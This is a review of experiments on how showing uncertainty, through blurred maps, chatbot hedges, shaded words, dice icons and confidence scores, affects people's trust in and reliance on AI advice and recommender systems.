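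Showing uncertainty on maps generally lowered trust, and more uncertainty lowered it further. People trusted maps with mostly low uncertainty about as much as maps that showed none, so being open about a little uncertainty did not increase trust. People lost trust mainly in the data and much less in the mapmaker. According to ASU News' *Showing uncertainty should build trust* (2026), the university's account of the research, ratings of accuracy dropped sharply while ratings of fairness and honesty barely changed. Srivastava told ASU News that people take visible uncertainty as a sign of unreliability rather than honesty.

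Lower trust in the blurred maps may be reasonable. The blur stood for small or variable samples, which readers of the sharp maps had no way of knowing about. If the estimates were shaky, lower trust was more appropriate, and a system that doesn't show its uncertainty is trusted more than it should be. The experiment measured only attitudes, though, so it cannot show whether readers of the blurred maps would have made better decisions. It does suggest that companies have an incentive to hide uncertainty, since a company that shows it could look worse than a competitor that doesn't.

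Other forms may reduce trust less. Srivastava and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Joslyn and colleagues in which people who saw weather maps with forecast intervals took better precautions and kept their trust in the forecasts. The experiment measured trust by whether participants would use the same type of forecast again. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the violin plot even raised trust. This may be because an interval or a violin plot shows the reader a range of possible values, whereas a blur shows only that something is uncertain.

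### Hedges in chatbot answers

Chatbots can express uncertainty in words, and Kim and colleagues tested whether the grammar of such a hedge matters. In their September 2023 experiment, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and most also had access to answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot with minor edits, and the researchers selected four right and four wrong ones.

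One group saw AI answers without hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). A fourth group saw no AI answers. The researchers assigned hedges to questions at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right.

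| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the system, confidence in its answers and willingness to use it, and significantly raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these measures. But when the two kinds of hedge were compared directly, they differed significantly only in their effect on willingness to use the system, so the study does not prove that first-person wording works better.

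An exploratory analysis separated the questions that the AI got right from those it got wrong:

| | Wrong AI answers rejected | Right AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 33.0% | 88.5% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 43.6% | 92.2% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 52.0% | 89.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 32.8% | 94.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 48.0% | 83.1% |

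In both groups, hedging an answer reduced overreliance more than it increased underreliance. Impersonal hedges changed behaviour mainly on the answers that contained them. People in the first-person group also rejected more of the wrong answers that had no hedge, so first-person hedges may have made them warier of the system in general. Participants' written comments afterwards fit this reading. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources.

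Random hedges could raise accuracy because they prompted people to check. With a first-person hedge, the share who said they had used the AI's answer fell from 73.2% to 57.4%, and the share who reported searching the web rose from 23.0% to 34.1%. A user with no other source to check would gain little. The system was also right only half the time, so being wary of it did less harm than it would with a more accurate chatbot.

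Hedges can reduce blind trust much more if they appear on the wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, September 2026) reports an experiment in which 210 people judged recordings of an AI that placed puzzle pieces following a person's instructions. Participants could not see which piece the AI had placed and had to decide from its messages whether to accept the move. With the AI's usual vague messages, they accepted 78% of wrong placements. Another group read precise descriptions of the chosen piece, with hedges only on moves that the researchers knew to be wrong. This group accepted 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of right ones.

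That is close to the selective caution designers want, although the precise descriptions also contributed to the improvement. But a real system can't reliably identify its wrong moves. When Poelitz and colleagues placed the hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, which detected errors only slightly better than chance, people deferred to the hedges but made no better decisions.

Uncertainty displays can also combine words and charts. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) tests a line of text about forecasters' confidence below a chart, and cites earlier research in which such combinations led to more risk-averse decisions. Designers who add hedging text to a chart should therefore check that it does not simply make users reject more recommendations, whether good or bad.

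### Marking the uncertain part of an answer

If only one of ten claims in a chatbot's answer is doubtful, a single hedge or percentage for the whole answer doesn't show users which claim to check. Kim and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which researchers highlighted the uncertain parts of computer code and search answers, with promising results.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail in an experiment with 192 people, 48 in each group. They followed Kim and colleagues' design, with eight hard medical questions, of which the AI answered four correctly. All groups saw the same answers, which came from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but the displays differed:

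- For the whole answer, a red bar showed a single uncertainty percentage, which the model had estimated when the researchers asked it to.
- For reasoning steps, a diagram linked the main claim to the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- For single words, red shading was darker where the model had given a lower probability to the word it chose. Users could move a slider to hide the less uncertain words.

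The fourth group saw no uncertainty display.

| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Confidence in own final answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

The most detailed display significantly increased agreement with the AI. Acceptance of right answers rose from 82.7% to 88.6%, and acceptance of wrong ones from 51.7% to 57.3%. The shading seems to have made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, perhaps because when only a few words were red, they assumed the rest of the answer was reliable.

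A word's probability is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may give "doctor" and "physician" similar probabilities, though the choice doesn't affect the facts, and then state a false dosage with high probability. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it distracting "visual noise".

The diagram of reasoning steps discouraged checking but did not raise agreement. With the diagram, people clicked on a source for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also felt less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people studied the diagram instead of looking elsewhere. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised the key information. Relying on the diagram in this way is risky when the system being checked produces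 both the arguments and the percentages.

The bar for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers but had no significant effect on agreement or checking. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's estimates without adjusting them. Such estimates are often overconfident, so a better-calibrated signal might have helped more.

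The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of detail. Each level used a different graphic and a different method of estimating uncertainty, and the diagram contained arguments that the other groups did not see in that form. The researchers argue that this is realistic because each level of detail needs its own method. Still, people may have responded to the level of detail, the red shading or the underlying numbers.

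Their results also complicate the common advice to make displays interactive. In *Data visualization in AI-assisted decision-making*, Neri, Marshall and colleagues (2025) reviewed 127 studies and found that users benefit most from interactive displays they can customise. But the two displays that increased agreement or reduced checking, the slider for shaded words and the diagram of reasoning steps, were both interactive.

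### Which differences have held up

Quantile dotplots have the best record. *MetaExplorer* cites three evaluations in which people drew conclusions from data better with dotplots than with intervals, and *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* cites an experiment in which people read probabilities more accurately from dotplots than from density plots. There is less evidence that dotplots improve decisions. Fernandes and colleagues' payoff figures come from one experiment, in which people had accurate forecasts and learned the outcome of each choice.

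Zhao and colleagues ran their experiment twice, and both groups used the model more when a display showed low uncertainty. The two runs had the same task and research team, and only 77 participants in total. Question marks had an advantage over violin plots in both runs, but it was not reliably significant.

For hedges, the evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues and Poelitz and colleagues both found that hedges reduced acceptance of wrong outputs, in two quite different tasks. But Villavicencio and colleagues' bar for the whole answer, on similar medical questions to Kim's, changed neither agreement nor accuracy. A red bar may simply have less effect than a sentence. Users may also have become more sceptical, since people without any display agreed with the AI 67% of the time in the 2026 experiment and 81% in the one from 2023. Many of the later participants said they already knew that chatbots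 make mistakes, and a warning has less to add for them. (The samples also differed, as Villavicencio and colleagues recruited mostly graduates.)

The main evidence for first-person wording comes from Kim and colleagues. They cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which reliance also depended on whether a system called ShapeBot wrote "I think" or "ShapeBot thinks". However, those phrases expressed belief rather than doubt.

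The remaining differences each rest on one study. Srivastava and colleagues' finding about blurred maps is the strongest because it comes from a controlled comparison, although it covers only one kind of blur and only attitudes. The evidence that size works better than transparency is much weaker, because Reyes and colleagues used a different game for each cue. To find out whether marking single words encourages overreliance, researchers would need to repeat Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment with the same graphic and estimates at every level of detail.

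## Experiments with confidence displays in recommender systems

Few researchers have tested confidence displays on people choosing from a list of recommended items. The two main studies date from 2003 and 2013, and both used films. Several later experiments described as studies of recommender systems involve advice tools instead, such as one that suggests which hours a delivery driver should work.

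### Dice beside risky films

In *Confidence Displays and Training in Recommender Systems* (2003), McNee, Lam and colleagues put dice beside some of the films that MovieLens recommended. One die meant low risk and two meant high risk, and films with fewer ratings counted as riskier. Participants chose a film to watch in three scenarios, which called for avoiding risk, taking risks or neither.

Shani and colleagues summarised the results ten years later. People avoided films marked with dice when the task called for caution and looked for them when it called for risk. In the neutral task, they asked for information about these films but tended not to choose them. This is good evidence that people can use a confidence display as designers intend, since they responded to the same symbol differently depending on the task. The reported results don't show whether people enjoyed the films they chose.

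According to the summary, most users noticed the dice, and most understood them after minimal training. According to the original abstract, a little training did help, but novices were less likely than experienced users to notice, understand or use the display. Both accounts could be true if most participants were experienced users, as the summary suggests.

The two accounts of satisfaction are harder to reconcile. Shani and colleagues report that the dice did not change users' attitude to MovieLens, and that trained users thought the recommendations more accurate when dice appeared. According to the abstract, however, training experienced users about the display "greatly reduced" their satisfaction with the system. The dice may have had little effect by themselves, and the training may have caused the drop. Experienced users may have assumed that all the suggestions were based on plenty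 of data until the training taught them otherwise. In that case their lower satisfaction would have been reasonable, but a company might still decide not to explain its display.

Experienced users also clicked on many of the risky films. Shani and colleagues suggest that these users may have been more interested in the study than in the task, or may already have seen the safer recommendations on earlier visits. A click on a risky item is therefore weak evidence that someone ignored the warning.

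### Which displays people can read

In the first of their two studies, Shani and colleagues tested whether people could read eleven different displays. The 32 participants were fourth-year engineering students in Israel. They saw a song recommendation with one of these displays beside it:

| Type | Displays |
|---|---|
| Fixed levels | Up or down arrow, traffic light, slot machine with smiling faces, signal bars like those on a phone, flower with coloured petals |
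| Continuous scale | Pie chart, fuel gauge |
| Interval | Plain interval, interval on a row of five stars |
| Confidence in every possible rating | Table of star ratings with a number beside each, bar chart of the same numbers |

For each display, participants said whether the system was confident (yes, somewhat or no) and chose a range for how confident it was, such as "between 60% and 80%". The researchers had set the confidence level, so they knew the right answers. They then explained the displays and repeated the test with the 26 students who stayed.

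People read the arrow and the fuel gauge most accurately. They did worst with the interval shown on five stars, perhaps because it looks like an ordinary film rating. Explanations significantly improved the results for only three displays: the star interval, the table of star ratings and, surprisingly, the fuel gauge. With the gauge, people could tell how confident the system was but had trouble deciding whether that counted as "confident".

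The arrow has only two levels, so Shani and colleagues concluded that the signal bars and the fuel gauge offered the best balance of detail and clarity. Engineering students probably read gauges and charts better than most people, so the general public might need more explanation.

### Judging films and image tags

The second study, also published in 2013, tested whether confidence displays help people recognise good recommendations. The 160 volunteers, mostly students, rated 10,945 recommendations online for a chance to win a camera. Some screens showed a photograph and three suggested lists of tags (keywords such as "beach"), while others showed a film and three films suggested as related. Participants marked each suggestion as relevant, somewhat relevant or not relevant, or answered that they didn't know.

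Each screen had at least one good suggestion and one poor one. The good tag lists came from people who had tagged the photographs. For the poor lists, the researchers replaced those tags with tags that often appear with them on other photographs. For films, they used a simple recommendation algorithm and picked some films with high relevance scores and others of the same genre with low scores.

The researchers generated the confidence levels themselves instead of using a real estimator. They drew them at random from a high range for good suggestions and a low range for poor ones, with deliberate exceptions in 10% of queries. A participant who simply followed the display would therefore have done well. Real estimators are much less reliable, so this was a favourable test of the display.

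Even so, none of the three displays (signal bars, fuel gauge and star interval) significantly improved accuracy for either tags or films. With tags there was little room for improvement, since people easily recognised the good and bad ones on their own. The star interval slightly reduced their accuracy.

Accuracy was lower for films, so a display could have helped more. But answers were scored against the algorithm's view of which films were related, and people may have had good reasons to disagree with it. Following the display would have brought their answers closer to the algorithm's, but there was no measurable shift, so participants seem to have relied mostly on their own judgement.

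The displays also slowed people down. Participants took less than 25 seconds on average to correctly identify good tags without a display, and more than 30 seconds with any of the three displays. The effect was weaker for films. Shani and colleagues suggest that people needed extra time to weigh two sources of information, especially when the display contradicted their own impression. The extra time might be worthwhile if it led to better judgements, as in some of the experiments on charts and hedges, but here it did not.

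Participants were more positive about the displays than their results justified. When asked whether the displays had helped, 22% said yes, 36% said somewhat, and 42% said no.

### Anchoring on the displayed confidence

In the 10% of queries that were exceptions, Shani and colleagues gave a poor suggestion a high confidence level. People then rated it relevant significantly more often. The share of "don't know" answers fell by almost the same amount, so the false confidence seems to have mainly persuaded people who were unsure.

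Shani and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, a cognitive bias that pulls people's estimates towards a value they have seen beforehand. *Is seeing believing?* (2003) had already reported experimental evidence of anchoring in recommenders. Users tended to rate items towards the prediction on the screen, whether or not it was accurate, although they could detect systems that manipulated the predictions. Anchoring can also corrupt a recommender's data. If someone gives a film four stars partly because the system predicted four, the new rating makes the prediction look more accurate than it was.

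Another possible explanation is that unsure participants reasonably trusted the displayed confidence, since high confidence usually did accompany good suggestions in this study. Anchoring, by contrast, can occur even when people know that a value is irrelevant, so researchers could separate the two explanations by telling some participants that the confidence levels were random. If those participants still leaned towards the displayed level, anchoring would be the better explanation. Either way, users of a real system accept a poor item because of a false signal.

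Half of the participants saw confidence levels from the start of the session, and the other half only from the midpoint. The early group was more likely to believe high confidence levels that were false, while the late group tended to judge poor suggestions on their merits (p < 0.04).

Shani and colleagues conclude that people need a few interactions with a display before they trust it. The late group may also have got used to judging for themselves and kept doing so. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because the late group had both more practice without the display and less experience with it. If the practice explains the result, designers could ask users for their own opinion before showing the system's confidence. The researchers advise caution about this result because the sessions were short and people would probably come to dislike a real system that was often confidently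 wrong.

A more recent experiment suggests that people can also be swayed by claims about a system's overall accuracy. Doppalapudi, Rahman and Rosen (2024), in *Seeing is Believing*, used advice systems that predicted survival after cancer surgery, liver disease and credit risk. Participants saw scatterplots, in which each dot was a patient or borrower and its colour showed the system's prediction. Most questions also included a statement of the system's accuracy, either as a number or as a word:

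| Word | Number |
|---|---|
| High | 90–95% |
| Medium | 75–80% |
| Low | 65–70% |

The researchers made up these accuracy levels and assigned them regardless of how well the systems performed. They recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and analysed the 71 who answered everything and passed at least one of two attention checks.

In one task, participants chose between two systems and strongly preferred the one with the higher stated accuracy. In the other, they agreed or disagreed with a single recommendation. The researchers had reversed some of the recommendations at random. Participants agreed more often when the stated accuracy was higher (p < 0.001), even though it did not indicate whether the recommendation was right.

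Doppalapudi and colleagues treat agreement as a measure of trust and recommend scatterplots to increase trust. But their analysis doesn't separate the original recommendations from the reversed ones, so the extra agreement may have included as much overreliance as appropriate reliance. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the scatterplots, which appeared in every version of both tasks. More than 75% of participants said they depended on the plots, but Shani and colleagues' results show that such answers can be unreliable.

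People also agreed with recommendations more often when the accuracy appeared as a word (p = 0.008). A word like "high" may be persuasive because it includes a judgement that readers of "91%" must make for themselves. That judgement can be wrong. As Doppalapudi and colleagues point out, if only 10% of people have a condition, a system that tells everyone they don't have it is 90% accurate. Calling this accuracy "high" would make a useless system sound reliable.

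The order in which participants saw the plot and the accuracy had no significant effect (p = 0.60). Order might have mattered if people had anchored on the first thing they saw. But each participant saw only one of three orders, which left about 24 people per group, too few to rule out a modest effect.

### Effects on trust, at first and over time

Some designers want users to question recommendations, even if they trust the system less as a result. Herrmanny and Doganguen (2017), in *The Impact of Prediction Uncertainty in Recommendations for Health-Related Behavior*, argue for this in health, where an unsuitable exercise goal could lead someone to overexert themselves. They suggest presenting exercise goals as starting points that users can change. This is easier with a daily amount of exercise than with a film, which a user can only accept or reject.

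They compared two small groups from separate studies, both of which received personal activity goals that they could adjust with a slider. The 25 people in one group saw only the goal. The 14 in the other also saw the recommendation's level of accuracy and a comment with a word such as "probably". Participants then rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5:

| | Without uncertainty | With uncertainty |
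|---|---|---|
| Felt encouraged to reconsider the goal | 2.96 | 3.93 |
| Felt encouraged to change the goal | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Trusted the system | 2.87 | 3.93 |
| Found the system transparent | 2.26 | 3.86 |
| Found the system exact | 2.73 | 3.50 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. If the display caused them, designers could encourage people to question a recommendation without losing their trust. But the first group used an online questionnaire, while the second used a smartphone app that showed them four different displays of uncertainty. All ten ratings in the study favoured the second group, including satisfaction and whether the system did "a good job", so people may simply have liked the app better. Herrmanny and Doganguen acknowledge the differences between the studies, and add that they presented uncertainty in a positive way, as confidence rather than possible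 error. They asked people only whether they felt encouraged to change their goals, and reported no figures on how many changed them.

*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested uncertainty displays with more at stake, in a field study of 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food for companies like Uber. The study recruited them in four American cities in September 2023. Each driver entered the hours they were free, and an advice system recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. The drivers used the system for seven days within a two-week period and could ignore its advice.

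The researchers randomly assigned drivers to one of four versions. The basic version showed average earnings for each hour and for the week. Another replaced the weekly total with daily totals, to test the effect of adding detail without showing uncertainty. A third added a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate to each average. The last kept these ranges but referred to what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, instead of what "you" were estimated to earn.

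| Version | Trust before the first day (1–5) | Drivers who finished all seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Averages only | 3.34 | 6 of 13 |
| Daily totals | 3.63 | 10 of 14 |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 7 of 12 |
| Ranges with changed wording | 3.37 | 11 of 12 |

Ranges significantly raised initial trust compared with averages alone (p = 0.028), but the changed wording removed the gain. Trust and reliance also seemed to develop more favourably with ranges during the week, but these effects fell just short of significance (p = 0.070 and p = 0.060). Chen and colleagues call the changed wording a hedge, but unlike the chatbot hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment, it includes no statement that the system is unsure. Drivers may have trusted the estimate less because it no longer seemed to be about them.

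The researchers conclude that the hedge reversed the gains in both trust and reliance, but the evidence on reliance is mixed. Almost everyone with the changed wording finished the study, while many drivers in the basic and range groups dropped out. If the least satisfied drivers left, the later averages for those groups would be too high. The result also depends on the measure of reliance. The published measure records whether drivers intended to use the system more, less or about as much the next day, and counts dropping out as less. In another analysis of the same data, Chen and colleagues counted only whether drivers kept up or increased their intended use. By that measure, drivers with the changed wording relied on the system significantly more than those with averages alone (p = 0.041).

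On the first day, drivers who thought the estimates were accurate trusted the system much more than those who did not, but this difference shrank as they gained experience with it over the week. Overall trust rose during the week, while drivers' intention to rely on the system fell. Trust explained only about 10% of the variation in reliance.

Interviews with seven drivers suggest that people do not always read a range as expressing uncertainty. One driver usually earned more than the average and so treated it as the low estimate. Two found the pessimistic figures hard to believe. Another, who had not seen ranges, thought that someone told to expect $12 to $18 would be disappointed by $14. Drivers who treat the top of the range as a target could lose trust in a system whose estimates are correct.

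This study has the most realistic setting of these studies, since the drivers' income depended on their choices and they could check the estimates against what they earned. But the researchers compared the versions on trust and reliance, not earnings, so the results don't show whether ranges helped drivers choose better hours.

### Items that people can judge for themselves

Shani and colleagues used the 200 most popular films in their data and let participants skip any they didn't know, so people had opinions about most of the films they rated. Participants could also often judge an image tag at a glance, and they had nothing to lose by being wrong. A traveller booking a hotel has less information and more at stake, because they find out whether the hotel suits them only after they arrive.

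Shani and colleagues expect confidence displays to be more useful for choices like this, since people in their study relied on the displays mainly when they were unsure. The benefit could depend heavily on the user's own knowledge. In an invented example, a display correctly identifies good items 80% of the time. A film fan who is right 95% of the time would do worse by following it, while a traveller who is right 55% of the time about unfamiliar hotels would gain 25 percentage points of accuracy. If the display were right only 40% of the time, the traveller would lose 15 points by following it and would be less able than the film fan to notice the problem.

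*You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that people predict their own ratings of films they haven't seen better than recommender systems do. It also predicts that this advantage is greatest where a system has little evidence, for example with films that few people have rated or that fall outside someone's usual genres. MovieLens used its dice to mark films with few ratings. If the prediction is right, users would often do best to trust their own judgement of a marked film, but McNee and colleagues' participants avoided marked films whenever the task called for caution.

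Few user studies of confidence displays in item recommenders have appeared in 2025 and 2026. Researchers have instead concentrated on producing better confidence scores and testing them on recorded data. *Conf-GNNRec* (2025) describes a method that brings recommenders' confidence closer to their accuracy. In *Uncertainty-aware Generative Recommendation* (2026), a system rejected requests when its confidence was low or removed doubtful items from the end of a list, which made the remaining lists more accurate.

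Tests on recorded data cannot show how people would react to a missing list or a low confidence score. Some users would also encounter these more often than others. In most of their experiments, Li and colleagues found higher uncertainty for people whose interests changed more from one item to the next, and uncertainty also tended to be higher for more varied lists. A recommender that marked or removed uncertain suggestions could therefore push users towards a narrower range of items, even if its confidence scores were accurate. To test this, researchers would have to follow people using a real recommender long enough to see what they choose and whether they like it.

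## Experiments with confidence scores on AI advice

Experiments on advice systems can directly test whether showing people a confidence score makes them reject more of the wrong advice or only changes how often they follow advice overall.

### The two-step design

Most of these experiments use the same two-step procedure as Schemmer and colleagues, with one answer before the advice and one after it. Psychologists call this a judge–advisor design. Some participants see a confidence score with the advice, and others see the advice alone. If the answer is a choice between options, researchers count how often people switch to the advice. If it is a number, they usually calculate the weight of advice:

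weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). Someone who values a house at $300,000, sees advice of $400,000 and settles on $350,000 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. Like a count of how often people switch answers, the weight doesn't measure whether the advice was right, and some recent experiments measured only reliance.

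The relative skill of the people and the AI can determine an experiment's result. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, list eight earlier experiments in which the AI did better alone than people did with its help. In one, people judged 51% of hotel reviews correctly on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone judged 87% correctly. Anything that makes people agree more often with such an AI will raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at noticing its mistakes.

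*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research on medical advice from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians and laypeople both deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Many real systems show their advice straight away, so experiments that first ask people for their own answer probably understate blind trust in ordinary use.

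### Following the score without deciding better

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age, occupation and marital status, along with how many in ten people with each trait earned more than that amount. After 20 practice cases, participants judged 40 more, choosing each time between their own prediction and the model's.

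Half of the participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. These scores were well calibrated. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases from five confidence ranges between 50% and 100%.

Without scores, people relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. With scores, they relied on it much more when its confidence was above 80%. The scores made little difference between 50% and 80%, although people seemed slightly warier of predictions below 60%. The pattern was the same for participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction. The scores made reliance more selective, but mainly by increasing it where the model was most confident, and there was little sign that they reduced overreliance.

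The scores also did not make final answers more accurate. A simple model helps to explain why. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the AI's confidence c is well calibrated, the person is right with probability h, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the probability that it is the AI is

c(1 − h) / [c(1 − h) + h(1 − c)]

When the AI and a person disagree, the AI is more likely to be right exactly when its confidence, c, is greater than the person's accuracy, h. For example, if someone who is right 65% of the time faces an AI that disagrees with 90% confidence, the AI has an 83% chance of being right, so the person should switch. If the AI's confidence is only 55%, that chance falls to 40%, and the person should keep their answer. This assumes that the person is still right 65% of the time on cases where the AI has low confidence.

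In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, participants were right 65% of the time overall and the model 75%. The cases the model was unsure about were also harder for people, who were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, so relying on their own answers in those cases did not help. When the model was confident, people already agreed with it in most cases, so switching to its answer more often changed few answers.

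The researchers tried to give half the participants an advantage by having them work with a model that they knew ignored marital status, the most informative of the eight facts. This did not significantly change how much they relied on the model or the effect of the scores. However, the reduced model was almost as accurate as the full one, so knowing someone's marital status was not much of an advantage.

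*Who Should I Trust* (2023) reports a similar result. People who saw the AI's confidence were right 72% of the time, no better than people who worked alone. People working alone already gave the right answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was right, so correct advice could not help much.

Bansal and colleagues had better results with 1,626 people, but they could not isolate the effect of the scores because everyone who received advice also saw a score. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, and they showed any advice before participants answered.

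On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI alone 84%, and people given the AI's advice with a confidence score 89%. People with advice and a score also did better than either people or the AI alone on the other two tasks. However, the advice might have helped just as much without the score.

Some participants also saw explanations, such as highlighted phrases that supported the AI's verdict. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over a confidence score alone. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people do worse when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was right.

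The researchers then tried a version that argued for both possible answers, but only when the AI's confidence was below its median. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. In each set of 50 reviews, 7 of the AI's 8 mistakes were in the less confident half, so the scores were informative. However, the AI was right about the other 18 of the 25 reviews in that half, so someone who rejected its advice on all 25 would have avoided 7 mistakes and made 18 new ones.

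### AIs that are better or worse than their users

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) varied the AI's accuracy in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*. In their experiment, 135 people sorted 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck". Each participant answered first, then saw advice from one of three image classifiers and answered again. About half saw a single highlighted category as advice. The others saw every category shaded green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

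The table shows how the confidence display changed the odds of two outcomes, compared with the single category:

| Classifier | Changing the first answer | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | +56% | −23% |
| About as accurate | +41% | No significant change |
| More accurate than people | −30% | +14% |

If 70% of final answers were right without the display, these changes would bring that to about 64% with the worst classifier and 73% with the best. People changed fewer answers with the best classifier but were right more often, which suggests that the display helped them reject bad advice selectively. They changed more answers with the worst classifier and were right less often, so overreliance probably rose. Because the worst classifier's scores were also the least well calibrated, the experiment can't show whether its low accuracy or its misleading scores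 caused the harm.

The effects may also be less certain than they look. Each group had only 20 to 24 people, and the published analysis adjusted for how distorted the photographs were but not for how well each group did before seeing advice. The shading also showed the AI's second and third choices, which the other participants never saw. Part of the benefit may have come from these alternatives, because someone who rejected the top suggestion could use them to find a better answer.

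Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, avoided this problem by showing everyone the alternatives. They asked 201 people to identify 19 plants and 13 animals in photographs. After a first answer, all participants saw the six possible labels in the AI's order of preference. About half also saw a percentage and a coloured bar for each label. Accuracy was as follows:

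| | First answer | Final answer, labels only | Final answer, labels and scores | AI's top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 36% | 52% | 57% | 59% |
| Plants | 27% | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Animals | 48% | 59% | 63% | 62% |

The scores significantly improved accuracy overall and for plants, but not for animals. Participants generally knew less about plants, so they probably relied more on the scores there. But the gain does not prove that they became more selective about when to follow the AI. Overall, they still did slightly worse than if they had always picked its top label, and their results varied less with scores than without (a standard deviation of 5 percentage points instead of 9). Both patterns would appear if the scores only persuaded more people to choose the top label, and the analysis did not separate cases where that label was right from cases where it was wrong.

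The scores also affected how sure people were of their own answers. Without scores, people who said they knew a lot about animals were more confident in their final answers than those who said they knew little. Showing scores raised confidence among people who claimed little knowledge and lowered it among those who claimed a lot. This was probably an improvement, because self-rated knowledge was a poor guide to accuracy.

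*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) has the most consistently positive results. A later review of this literature reports that uncertainty information significantly improved people's performance in all three of the paper's experiments. But the researchers used the right answers to construct the uncertainty estimates, so that they would be well calibrated. A working system does not have the right answers, so the experiments show how much good estimates could help but do not measure the benefit of a real product.

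Showing calibrated uncertainty may not be enough. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) found it inadequate by itself and favoured presenting it as a frequency, such as "7 times out of 10". But Zhang and colleagues had already used frequencies, and accuracy did not rise.

Feedback may explain some of the differences between experiments. Zhang, Bansal and Tejeda Lemus all told participants after each question whether they had been right. Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such feedback can influence people more than stated confidence, even when that confidence is accurate. A doctor who waits months to learn whether a diagnosis was right might depend more on the confidence score.

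### Random outcomes and gaps in knowledge

All these displays combined aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in one figure. Two recent projects tested whether people respond differently when they know which kind they are seeing.

*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on house prices, with 80 people in each. In the first, participants estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a price range from a simulated AI, and could then revise their estimates. With 3% uncertainty, for example, a $100,000 valuation became a range of $97,000 to $103,000. The researchers told half the participants that the range reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric) and the other half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic).

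People relied less on the advice as the range widened. For a participant whose first estimate lay outside the AI's range, the researchers' regression implies these weights of advice:

| Description of the uncertainty | 10% uncertainty | 80% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Epistemic | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Reliance seems to have fallen faster when the AI lacked knowledge, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). People whose first estimate lay inside the AI's range changed it much less, presumably because they thought the AI had confirmed it. This is a weakness of showing ranges, because an AI with less knowledge gives a wider range, which is more likely to contain the user's first estimate.

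In the second experiment, half the participants saw only the total range. The other half also saw separate levels for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was similar in both groups, at 0.48 and 0.45. People who saw the two levels responded about equally to each kind of uncertainty. Their average weight was 0.88 when both were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. Showing the levels also seemed to make people more likely to reject advice outright when either kind was high, though this came from an exploratory analysis.

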